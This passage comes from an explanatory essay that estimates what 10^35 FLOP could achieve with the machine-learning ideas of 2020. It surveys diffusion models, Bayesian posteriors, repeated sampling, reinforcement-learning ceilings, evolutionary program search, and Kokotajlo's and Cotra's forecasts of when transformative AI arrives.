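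### Predicting the words in any order

Another way to learn more from the same text is to change what the model predicts. An ordinary language model predicts each token from those before it. A masked diffusion model hides a random share of the tokens and predicts them from the visible ones on both sides. It generates text by starting with every token hidden and filling them in over several steps. A ten-token sentence gives an ordinary model the same ten predictions on every pass, but there are 1,023 ways to hide at least one of its tokens, so a diffusion model rarely trains on exactly the same problem twice.

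When every token is new, earlier studies found that diffusion language models can need 16 times more compute to match autoregressive ones. To test what happens when the text repeats, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens, for up to 800 passes (*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, 2025). With 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models reached their lowest loss, 3.71, after about 50 passes and then began to overfit. The diffusion models reached 3.55 after 500 passes and were still improving.

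Using the formula for the value of repeated text, they put R at about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for ordinary ones. They also estimated how much compute diffusion needs before it overtakes:

C ≈ 190·U^2.17

By this formula, diffusion models trained on 100 million unique tokens overtake autoregressive models at about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. For 300 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 6 × 10^33 FLOP, roughly ten million times more than Grok 4 used but well below 10^35. If the formula held that far, diffusion would lose with today's compute but win with 10^35 FLOP. However, the formula comes from experiments with at most 100 million tokens, and Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that larger experiments may change it.

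After training on 500 million tokens, the best diffusion model also beat the best ordinary one on seven of nine practical tests, for example by 79% to 68% on science questions. On several of the nine tests, both models scored close to chance.

The comparison may be unfair to ordinary models, because Prabhudesai and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.1 throughout, which Kim and colleagues found far too low for repeated text. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of diffusion's advantage to the random hiding of tokens, and reports that ordinary models do as well or better with similar random disruption and weight decay. Prabhudesai and colleagues had found that hiding tokens didn't help an ordinary model, but they tried it for only 50 passes. Training an ordinary model on 16 different orderings of each sequence did bring it close to the diffusion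 model.

The two groups agree that varying the task makes repeated text more useful, but disagree about whether this requires a diffusion model. The disagreement matters for someone limited to the ideas of 2020, because dropout and weight decay were standard by then, while this kind of diffusion model for text dates only from about 2021.

### Averaging over every plausible network

Ensembles can be seen as a cheap substitute for something more ambitious. Instead of choosing one setting of a network's weights, a Bayesian neural network considers all of them and gives each a weight according to Bayes' rule:

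p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) · p(w)

Here w is a complete setting of the weights, p(w) is how plausible it was before training, and p(data | w) is how well it predicts the training data. The network's prediction is the average of the predictions from every w, each counted in proportion to p(w) p(data | w). Solomonoff induction averages over programs in the same way. The average has no simple formula, so a computer has to approximate it by drawing samples of w.

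The most accurate known way to do this is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It treats w as the position of a ball on a frictionless landscape where better settings are lower. The computer gives the ball a random push, follows its path for many small steps, records where it ends up, and repeats. A correction step removes the error from approximating the path. The average converges on the exact answer as the number of samples grows, but every small step requires a calculation over the whole training set.

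In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used hundreds of specialised chips to calculate Bayesian posteriors more exactly for modern networks, including a 20-layer image classifier. The result beat both ordinary training and ensembles on images like those in the training set. It did surprisingly badly on corrupted images, so a more exact calculation isn't always more useful.

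Later researchers have mostly treated the method as a reference point. *Looking at the posterior* (2022), for example, uses ensembles as a more practical approximation. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that nobody can be sure the ball has travelled far enough, a problem that more compute doesn't fully solve. The ball may have explored one valley thoroughly and missed a better one.

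With 10^35 FLOP of compute, the method would become feasible for language models. Each step for a model of GPT-3's size needs a calculation over all 300 billion training tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-3's entire training run. The budget would allow about 3 × 10^11 steps, or three million samples if each took 100,000 steps. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for such a large network, or how much better the method would be than a good ensemble.

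Even an exact Bayesian average over a model's weights would leave some uncertainty that more compute can't remove. If two settings of the weights were equally plausible beforehand and predict the training text equally well, they remain equally probable however long the computer runs, even if they give completely different answers to a question that the text doesn't settle. Only new evidence, from more text or from experiments, can decide between them.

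## Experiments with search, reinforcement learning and evolutionary methods

Some methods can make progress without new text because they produce their own attempts and keep those that score well. They need a score that can be checked, and often a simulator in which to make the attempts. Games, mathematics and programming provide both, so nearly all the experiments come from those fields.

### More tries at the same problem

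The simplest of these methods asks a trained model for many answers and tests each one. If one try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 - (1-p)^k

If each independent try has a 10^(-12) chance of success, a trillion tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and three trillion have a 95% chance. A trillion times more compute therefore makes a nearly impossible task feasible.

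Extra compute helps much less with a long task when a test can check only the final result. Suppose the model gets each step right 1% of the time. Every extra step divides the chance of completing the whole task by 100, so a trillion times more tries adds only six steps to the longest feasible task. The same increase adds 40 steps if the model gets each one right half the time, and about 260 if it does so 90% of the time. If a test can check every step separately, six steps at 1% each take about 600 tries instead of a trillion.

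Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far repeated tries go in practice. They collected up to 10,000 answers per problem from language models of the time and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct:

| Model and task | Solved with one try | Solved with many tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 tries) |
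| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 tries) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, faults in real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 tries) |
| All eight Pythia models, programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000 tries) |

The best single-attempt system fixed 43% of the software faults, and a weaker model beat that just by making repeated attempts. The mathematics result is less impressive than it looks, because many of the answers are small whole numbers that a model with 160 million parameters could sometimes hit by luck in 10,000 guesses. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found more than 90% of it valid, but those answers came from a much larger model on easier problems.

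The share of problems solved, c, often followed the curve c = exp(a·k^b), where k is the number of tries per problem. Drawing this curve through Gemma-2B's two results gives about 77% at a trillion tries. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP per problem, which is far too much to be practical today. With 10^35 FLOP, it could be done for 25 billion problems. But the estimate extends the curve by eight orders of magnitude, and some models didn't follow it closely even within the measured range.

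### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A project also has to recognise the right answer when it appears. On the competition mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 tries and to 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues then chose one answer per problem without an answer key, either by taking the most common answer or by having another model score them. Over the same range, the best method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% correct. Taking the most common answer fails when the right one appears once in 10,000 tries, because thousands of wrong answers outnumber it.

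Automatic tests help only if they make very few mistakes. If a test always accepts right answers but also accepts a fraction f of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + f·(1-p))

If p is 10^(-12), a test that wrongly accepts one bad answer in a million would pass about a million wrong answers for every right one. A trillion tries are useful only if the test wrongly accepts fewer than one bad answer in a trillion. A program that checks formal proofs may be that reliable, but ordinary software tests are not. In the set of software faults, 11.3% of problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In the programming contests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions known to be correct.

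More compute makes the flaws in a test more damaging, just as a bigger engineering search finds more designs that score higher in simulation than they should. A program that passes an unreliable test one time in a thousand will almost certainly pass at least once if the search runs it often enough.

### A game that brute force could finish

Some problems are small enough for an old method to solve given enough time. One is *Arkanoid*, a Nintendo game modelled on *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy rows of bricks. Boing Boing (2019) reported that a programmer used brute-force search to find the fastest way through the game.

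Trying every possible sequence of inputs is infeasible. The controller has eight buttons, so there are 256 possible inputs per frame, and 11 minutes at 60 frames a second is 39,600 frames. That gives about 10^95,000 sequences, and a trillion times more compute would extend the search by only five frames, or a twelfth of a second. But most inputs make no difference, because moving the paddle doesn't affect the ball until the two meet. The programmer reduced the search to the decisions that matter, according to his notes on TASVideos, a site for speedruns made with software tools. The reduced search took about a year on six processor cores and produced a run of 11 minutes and 12.57 seconds. With a trillion times more compute, it would take about 30 microseconds.

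Before the year of computing, he had to write a fast copy of the game that behaved exactly like the original, which was arguably the harder part. He fed the inputs from a 2007 speedrun into his copy, compared its memory with that of an emulator, and fixed every difference until the whole run played back perfectly. A small error in how the ball bounces would have led the search to solutions that fail in the real game.

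The search also saved time by dropping any path on which the player lost a ball, so it wasn't fully exhaustive. A later, faster run loses a ball in one round, as a comment on TASVideos points out, so the earlier search could not have found it. More compute would let a programmer remove such shortcuts, if the simulator is accurate.

### Exchanging training for search in Hex

For harder games, researchers combine search with learning. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, starts with a neural network with random weights and learns by playing against itself, without any human games. Before each move, it uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations. The search finds better moves than the network would alone, so the network learns by imitating them. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

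In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of pieces. The boards ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. He compared 2,800 snapshots of the models by running 1,024 matches between each pair. Training took only about 500 hours on graphics cards.

Between random and perfect play, every tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. Jones summarises this as a rule that a player with twice the compute wins about two thirds of the time. Each additional row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If that continued, a trillion times more compute would extend perfect play from a 9 by 9 board to about 23 by 23.

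A method that lists every position would gain far less. Each cell is empty or holds one player's piece, so the 19 cells added in going from a 9 by 9 board to a 10 by 10 board multiply the number of arrangements by up to 3^19, or about a billion. Going to 11 by 11 multiplies it by up to another ten billion. A trillion times more compute would therefore allow only one extra row and column, instead of 14 of each. A neural network does better because it can apply what it learned in one position to similar ones. However, nobody has tested Jones's curve on boards as large as 23 by 23.

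Jones also tested how far extra search during a match can make up for less training. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed to search about 15 times as many positions per move to play equally well. He had expected search to need much less compute than training, and suggested that the two are comparable because search finds a good move in only one position while training has to prepare for all of them. But he varied search only from 1 to 512 positions, and each model's gains eventually levelled off, so this isn't enough evidence to say that a trillion times more search would replace ten orders of magnitude of training. The player also has to repeat the search at every move, whereas training happens only once.

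*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar scaling results for Connect Four and Pentago. In all three games, a program can simulate play perfectly from the rules and score it perfectly by who wins, which is possible for few problems outside games.

### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. Developers typically give a language model a mathematics problem, have it generate several solutions, and adjust its weights to make solutions with the right answer more likely. Progress levels off differently than it does in ordinary text prediction, because a success rate can't exceed 100% and may stop rising well below that.

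Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-card time comparing training recipes, mostly on a model with eight billion parameters. Every 100 training steps, they generated 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted the success rate R with

R(C) = R₀ + (A - R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

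where R₀ is the starting rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B how steeply it improves. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run closely predicted the remaining 50,000.

Their best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61 and a B of about 2. At that B, 1% of the possible gain remains at ten times C_mid, and a millionth remains at 1,000 times C_mid. If the curve holds, spending a trillion times more compute on the same model and problems would add almost nothing after the first few orders of magnitude.

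Other uses of compute did raise the ceiling. Raising the answer limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but improved the final result, and so did larger batches. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Someone with the fairy's machines should therefore increase several of these at once. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute, which would help them choose these settings.

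Rounding errors can also lower the ceiling. The software that generated answers and the software that updated the weights calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the final layer, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. But undoing this fix in the final recipe made little difference to the smaller model, so its benefit depends on what else is in the recipe.

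*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) suggests that the training problems, the quality of the automatic checker and the model's design can all change the best performance that training can reach, while choices such as how to sample answers mostly affect how quickly training approaches it. Extra compute doesn't automatically provide better problems or checkers.

### Why the starting model matters

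Reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could control everything the model had learned beforehand. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then rewarded them only when they found every move in a puzzle's solution.

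Each move consists of four tokens from a vocabulary of 81, so a network that picked tokens at random would find a particular move about once in 43 million tries and a particular pair of moves about once in 2 × 10^15. A trillion tries would be plenty for a one-move puzzle but would have only a 0.05% chance of solving a two-move puzzle. AlphaZero can start from random play because every decisive game against itself gives it useful feedback.

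Models that had trained on more human games scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Their success rate rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and this gain grew with the logarithm of the number of human-game tokens they had trained on. A smaller test with a language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't fully make up for a shortage of text, because its results depend on what the model has already learned from people.

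For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Shen and colleagues didn't estimate a ceiling because most of their runs stopped before levelling off, and they caution that short runs can't reliably identify one. The same caution applies to the ceiling of 0.61 that Khatri and colleagues inferred from less than two orders of magnitude of compute.

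### Finding new solutions or repeating old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new ways to solve problems or only makes them use known ones more often. The answer matters more when compute is abundant, because anyone with a reliable test of correctness could sample the original model until it succeeds.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it always solves the first and never solves the second. Its average success rate on one try has risen from 1% to 50%. But with 1,000 tries per problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would still solve only the first.

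Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning often raised the success rate on one try while reducing the share of problems solved within 1,024 tries, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised both, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. Shen and colleagues found that training on hard chess puzzles brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, but also reinforced some wrong moves.

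To look for new strategies, Cheng and colleagues compared the original and trained models, using 16 answers per question from each model. The average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16. Such a strategy may not be new, because one that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. To show that a strategy is new, researchers would have to sample the original model many more times, which would be easy with much more compute.

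Reinforcement learning also involves many steps that must run in sequence. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues had 7,400 updates. If each update waits for a 14,000-token answer, the run needs about 10^8 sequential steps. Their software reduced the waiting by using answers generated with weights up to eight updates old. As with small-batch training, faster chips would remove this problem but more chips would not.

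### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies train a network without backpropagation. The computer makes n copies, adds different random changes to all the weights of each copy, and scores the results. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well:

w_new = w + (α/n) · Σ s_i·ε_i

Here ε_i is the set of random changes in copy i, s_i is how far that copy's score was above average, and α is the size of the update. The score doesn't need a usable slope, so it can be the result of a whole game or the number of tests a program passes.

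The usual objection to evolution strategies is that each copy yields only one number, while backpropagation computes how every weight should change. If a billion weights all mattered independently, accurately estimating those changes would take about a billion copies. Scoring a copy takes about a third of the arithmetic of an ordinary training step on the same data, so evolution strategies would need roughly 300 million times more compute than backpropagation. A trillionfold increase would be more than enough, but backpropagation could do the same job with a tiny fraction of the compute.

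Qiu, Gan and colleagues (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, 2025) found the method much more practical than this calculation suggests. They used it to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, without first reducing the number of values to search. A plausible explanation is that a pretrained model needs changes in relatively few of the billions of possible directions. If so, the result doesn't show that evolution strategies could train such a model from scratch.

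The copies can run at the same time, which suits a project with a huge number of chips, but the updates have to happen one after another. More copies make each update more accurate. Once the updates are accurate enough, though, adding copies doesn't reduce the number of updates needed.

### Evolving programs with language models

AlphaEvolve applies evolution to computer programs instead of weights. A person supplies a starting program and a function that scores its results. AlphaEvolve picks a promising program from its database and prompts a language model to change it, including earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt. The system then runs the new program, scores it, and adds it to the database.

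The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that, when applied repeatedly, multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports a method with 48 that works for complex numbers. Other methods used fewer than 49, but they didn't extend to larger matrices by treating blocks as single numbers. The practical gain is modest. For matrices with about a million rows, one would apply the method ten times over, which saves about 19% of the multiplications compared with Strassen's method, since (48/49)^10 is about 0.81.

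Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. At Google, it found better ways to schedule work in data centres and sped up part of the software used to train the language model that AlphaEvolve uses.

Comparing AlphaEvolve with its predecessor, FunSearch, suggests that it would be wasteful to use extra compute only for more attempts and not also for better ones. FunSearch used small language models and needed millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve used more capable models and needed only thousands. AlphaEvolve also improved as the underlying model did, whereas larger models had not helped FunSearch. The two systems differ in other ways, such as how much feedback the model receives, so better models don't account for all of the thousandfold reduction in samples.

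*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open version of AlphaEvolve that matches or beats the original's reported results on five of nine problems. This indicates that the approach doesn't depend on Google's own models, although the comparison wasn't controlled. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several other open systems and cites new results on how hard it is to find approximate solutions to problems such as planning the shortest round trip.

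All these systems rely on the scoring function. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, because no program can score them. Even in mathematics, writing a good scoring function can take many months. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent that long discovering the hidden constraints and the scores that would lead it to valid solutions. With faster computers, they would see sooner what a badly chosen score produces, but someone would still have to notice what was wrong with it.

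Time can also be a limit. The improved matrix program came from 15 successive changes, and scoring a single program can take about 100 hours of computing. Researchers can spread the scoring over many machines, but they have to find the changes one after another.

### Searching for better ways to learn

The same approach can search for new network designs or training rules. An outer program proposes a design or rule, an inner program trains a network with it, and the outer program uses the result to choose the next proposal. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay preferred this to training bigger networks, hoping it would lead to fundamental advances in algorithms.

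If each test takes as much compute as training GPT-3, 10^35 FLOP is enough to test about 3 × 10^11 designs. Random search would gain little from so many tests. If design quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 random designs is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 100 trillion is only about 7.7 above. A search that builds on its earlier successes could do far better, as long as small improvements to a design measurably raise its score.

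Extra compute would also let researchers test every candidate at the size they intend to use, instead of relying on results from small networks, which can be misleading. They would still need plenty of test data to rule out candidates that scored well by chance.

Meta-learning goes further and uses gradients to improve the learning process itself. For example, it might look for starting weights from which a network can learn any of several tasks in a few steps. For a single weight w, one training step gives

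w' = w - η·L'(w)

where L is the training loss, L' its slope and η the step size. A small change in w then changes w' by a factor of 1 - η·L''(w), where L'' is the curvature of the loss. Calculating this factor takes second derivatives, so many methods simply treat it as 1. If η is 0.1 and L'' is 5, the true factor is 0.5. After ten such steps, the starting value has only a thousandth of the influence that the shortcut assumes.

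Another reader of the essay speculated that more compute could make exact second-order gradients practical and make meta-learning work, much as faster hardware did for deep learning around 2012. The calculation needs only the product of the matrix of second derivatives with a vector, which a standard technique finds using a few times the compute of an ordinary gradient. It doesn't need the full matrix, which would have 3 × 10^22 entries for GPT-3's 175 billion weights.

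Memory is a bigger obstacle. To work backwards through a training run, the computer has to either store the weights at every step or recalculate them. For GPT-3, with about 100,000 steps and 350 gigabytes of weights, storing them all would take 35 petabytes. In the thought experiment, that much memory is also available.

Even an exact gradient can be useless over many steps. If each step multiplies a small change by 1.1, the change grows by a factor of 10^41 after 1,000 steps. The gradient correctly describes the effect of an extremely small change in the starting weights, but not the effect of a change of normal size. Evolution strategies can help because they make changes of normal size and score the results. Both methods still need a range of training tasks that resembles what the network will eventually have to learn, and compute alone doesn't produce one.

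### Whether discovered algorithms count as new ideas

AlphaZero easily satisfies the frozen-ideas condition, which allows discoveries by any search method known at the chosen date. Its designers supply the rules of the game and a learning method from 2017, and it learns strategy entirely by playing against itself.

AlphaEvolve is harder to classify, because its language models were trained on a great deal of recent research. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, a model improves an image classifier by adding weight decay, and its output describes a newer training method as generally better than the one in the program. This information evidently came from the model's training text, not from search. AlphaEvolve's results therefore can't show what the same kind of search would have found in 2020. A fair test of the ideas of 2020 would require a language model trained only on text from before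 that date.

People can also add ideas during a search. If researchers see it fail, rewrite the scoring function and start again, they deserve part of the credit for the result. The loose version of the thought experiment allows such changes. In the strict version, researchers would have to choose the scoring function and the range of possible designs before starting, and keep them unchanged.

That range limits what the search can discover, as the virtual genome does in Crystal Nights. A program that can write arbitrary code could in principle have found the transformer. If each test took as much compute as all the experiments in the original transformer paper, 10^35 FLOP would cover 2.5 × 10^15 tests. Blind search could then try every combination of 17 choices with eight options each, or about 51 bits. Most of the transformer's parts already existed in 2016, so a search that started from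 them might have needed no more choices than that. But somebody would have had to include those parts among the options without knowing that they were the right ones.

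## From what could be built to what would probably happen

Kokotajlo sketches five things people could build with 10^35 FLOP, estimates the probability that at least one of them would be transformative, and uses that probability to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. The estimate and the forecast each need their own argument, because something can be possible with a given amount of compute and still be unlikely to exist by any particular date.

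### Five claims inside "it could be done"

Someone who says that a large increase in compute would produce transformative AI is making at least five claims:

- the compute arrives;
- memory, bandwidth and time allow the design to run, including any steps that have to wait for earlier ones;
- the design works;
- somebody builds it in the period in question;
- the result changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

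The probability that all five hold is their product, with each one estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Take invented figures for a run of 10^29 FLOP before some deadline: 80% that the compute arrives, 90% that the rest of the machine keeps up, 25% that the design works, 80% that somebody builds it, and 70% that it has the stated effect. The product is 10%, so anyone who considered only whether the design works would overestimate by a factor of two and a half. (That is for one design, and others might succeed where it fails.)

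*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* assumes that the compute, memory and bandwidth are available. It also removes most of the waiting, because the fairy in its story makes computers faster instead of more numerous. It largely assumes that somebody builds the designs, since companies in the story spend the whole 10^35 FLOP on single projects. Its probability therefore covers only whether a design works and whether the result is transformative. A real-world forecast also has to account for the hardware, the waiting time and whether anybody would build the designs.

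### Running 10^35 FLOP on real machines

A current AI chip does about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak and draws about 1,000 watts, so it does about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Training runs rarely get much more than half of the peak speed, and cooling and networking use power too, so 10^12 FLOP per joule is a generous round figure. At that efficiency, 10^35 FLOP takes 10^23 joules, which is roughly 900 years of the world's electricity output, or about three million years of running a one-gigawatt data centre. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $1.4 quadrillion, more than ten times what the world economy produces in a year.

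A run of 10^29 FLOP, six orders of magnitude above GPT-3, would need a millionth of that energy, or about 28 terawatt-hours. That is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output, and the same data centre would finish the run in about three years. Energy therefore rules out +12 OOMs for the foreseeable future but doesn't rule out +6.

If the fairy's machines draw as much power as before, they do 10^24 FLOP per joule. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules, some 3,000 times more than these machines would use for a whole FLOP. A computer working at that physical minimum would need about 80 terawatt-hours for 10^35 FLOP, or 2% of the yearly electricity output of the United States, if each FLOP erased 1,000 bits. One commenter on the essay thought it would need 10,000 times the yearly US output, which is too high for the minimum but close to the figure for today's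 chips.

If only arithmetic became faster, memory bandwidth and the wait for consecutive calls would also stop some of the designs. GPT-7's parameters take up 2 × 10^17 bytes at two bytes each, which about a million current chips could hold. The chips have to read every parameter once to produce one token. At roughly 8 × 10^12 bytes per second per chip, this takes about a fortieth of a second, however fast the chips can multiply. Amp's 50,000 generations of 100 million consecutive calls each would take about 4,000 years, even at one token per call. Spreading the parameters over more chips would help until communication between the chips became the bottleneck.

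In *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, Shimi, Collman and Perret argue that Kokotajlo is inconsistent, because he wants to avoid assuming any breakthroughs in software but his scenario needs several in hardware. They took a quick look at Cotra's forecast, acknowledging that they hadn't studied her full report, and concluded that nearly all the hardware progress in it came from technologies that don't yet work or can't yet be produced at scale. Their objection applies to anyone who expects +12 OOMs to arrive, which Kokotajlo does not.

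### Cotra's distribution and the forecast built on it

Cotra's forecast starts from a requirements distribution, which gives the probability that a given amount of compute would be enough to train a transformative model with the ideas of 2020. Its median is roughly 10^35 FLOP, so it gives about a 50% chance that +12 OOMs would be enough.

Cotra built the distribution from several biological estimates and gave little weight to the one for evolution. For the most important ones, she started from the computing power of the human brain and estimated how much compute it would take to train a network of similar power. That depends on how far ahead the system has to plan. Each training example needs vastly more compute if it takes a year, rather than a second, to find out whether an action was good. She therefore made separate estimates for different planning horizons. According to Astral Codex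 Ten, the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, and keeping only the one for a brain-like system that plans over hours to days would barely change the result.

To get a date, she then modelled how the price of compute falls, how much more companies are willing to spend, and how much algorithms improve. Kokotajlo describes the first two as moving rightward through the distribution and better algorithms as shifting the whole distribution to the left. In symbols, if F(x) is the probability that x orders of magnitude more compute than in 2020 would be enough, then

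P(transformative AI is possible by year y) = F(c(y) + a(y))

where c(y) is the growth in physical compute and a(y) the saving from better algorithms, both in orders of magnitude. If compute has grown by four orders of magnitude and algorithms have saved two, the forecast for that year is F(6).

Under this formula, the date depends heavily on the growth rates. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox checked such forecasts against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. At a constant 3.6-fold a year, +12 OOMs takes about 22 years, which means about 2042 if we count from 2020. At 10.7-fold, it takes less than 12 years, which means about 2032. Cotra's median was later, around 2050, partly because her model doesn't let spending outgrow the economy forever. When Crox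 put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version, its date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Most of the error came from algorithms. Cotra expected them to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI estimates that they improved by 200% a year. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly measure how close they are to it, and she noted that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Measured progress has been much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

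The commenter David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, has a more basic objection about the frozen ideas themselves. To estimate how much less efficient the algorithms of 2020 were than the brain, Cotra compared other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She settled on about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. But most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. The same answer can't be right for every date, because twenty years of algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by 2.3 orders of magnitude at 30% a year, and by 9.5 at 200% a year. If the objection holds, Cotra's distribution gives little information about what the ideas of 2020 in particular could do, and the thought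 experiment is partly meant to fill that gap by looking at actual methods.

### Kokotajlo's 90%

Kokotajlo gives a 90% probability that 10^35 FLOP would be enough. He would say 99% based only on his own view of the arguments, but he lowers it to allow for possibilities he hasn't thought of and for the people who disagree with him.

He argues that even 80% would bring Cotra's median forward by about ten years, from around 2050 to around 2040. (In a later reply he put it in the late 2030s.) One can estimate the shift by assuming that raising the probability at +12 OOMs from 50% to 80% multiplies the probability of every smaller requirement by the same factor, 1.6. The new median is then the year in which her model's probability had reached 31%, since 31% × 1.6 is about 50%. With his own 90%, it would be the year in which her model's probability had reached 28%.

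This argument depends heavily on the extra probability being spread "in proportion". Kokotajlo acknowledged in his reply to the reviewers that someone could put all of it between +9 and +12. Their expectations for the next decade then wouldn't change, because he didn't expect compute to grow by more than about six orders of magnitude in that time.

When he wrote the essay, he found it hard to imagine how all five designs could fail. After talking to people who put the probability below 80%, he posted a list of ways they could all fail. The first is that scaling laws break. GPT models had followed a steady trend over five orders of magnitude, but that doesn't guarantee another five. He gave a 20% chance that progress would level off within the next six orders of magnitude, and perhaps an 80% chance that Amp would fail if it did, which makes a 16% chance that Amp fails for this reason. He expected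 OmegaStar to have problems too, but thought the other three designs would be less affected.

He suggested LSTMs as a possible precedent for such a break. Later comparisons with transformers don't support this very well, since LSTMs kept improving with compute, only more slowly. A shortage of text is a better candidate. Fresh text runs out at about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock. That is 5.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, just inside the range he was worried about.

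### How much five designs add up to

Part of the essay's appeal is that it offers five different routes, which makes it seem very unlikely that all of them would fail. If each design has a 50% chance of working and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 - 0.5^5 = 97%.

Suppose instead that all five depend on one premise that is 60% likely to be true. If it is true, each design works five times in six, and if it is false, none does. Each design still has a 50% chance, because 0.6 × 5/6 is 0.5, but the chance that at least one works is now

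0.6 × (1 - (1/6)^5) = 60%.

Using five designs instead of one therefore adds 47 percentage points if the designs are independent and 10 if they all share a premise. Five independent designs would reach Kokotajlo's 90% if each had a 37% chance of working. If the designs all share a premise, that premise must be at least 90% likely, however many designs there are.

The five designs' chances of success are partly linked. OmegaStar and Amp both assume that larger trained networks keep gaining general skills. Crystal Nights and Neuromorph are meant for the case where that assumption fails because today's networks lack some ingredient, so they might work even if OmegaStar and Amp don't. But both, like Amp's evolutionary stage, need a search in which partial successes score better than failures. All the designs except perhaps Skunkworks also need training tasks or scores that reward the abilities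 that matter in the outside world.

If OmegaStar and Amp share one premise, Crystal Nights and Neuromorph share another, and Skunkworks stands alone, the same numbers as before give each pair a 58% chance of at least one success and the whole set a 91% chance. This happens to match Kokotajlo's answer, but it assumes that the two premises are unrelated and that each design has a 50% chance. His own estimates were higher than 50%, even for Neuromorph. Someone who gives the two simulation designs 5% each and thinks Skunkworks would be useful but not transformative would get a total only slightly above the 58% from the first pair.

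### If +12 is enough, what about +6?

Kokotajlo was considering 12 extra orders of magnitude of compute only to learn about 6, so Shimi asked why the first case should be evidence about the second. He argued that if somebody shows they could make a product with 10^12 dollars, that is no reason to think they could make it with 10^6, because they would have described the cheaper version if it worked.

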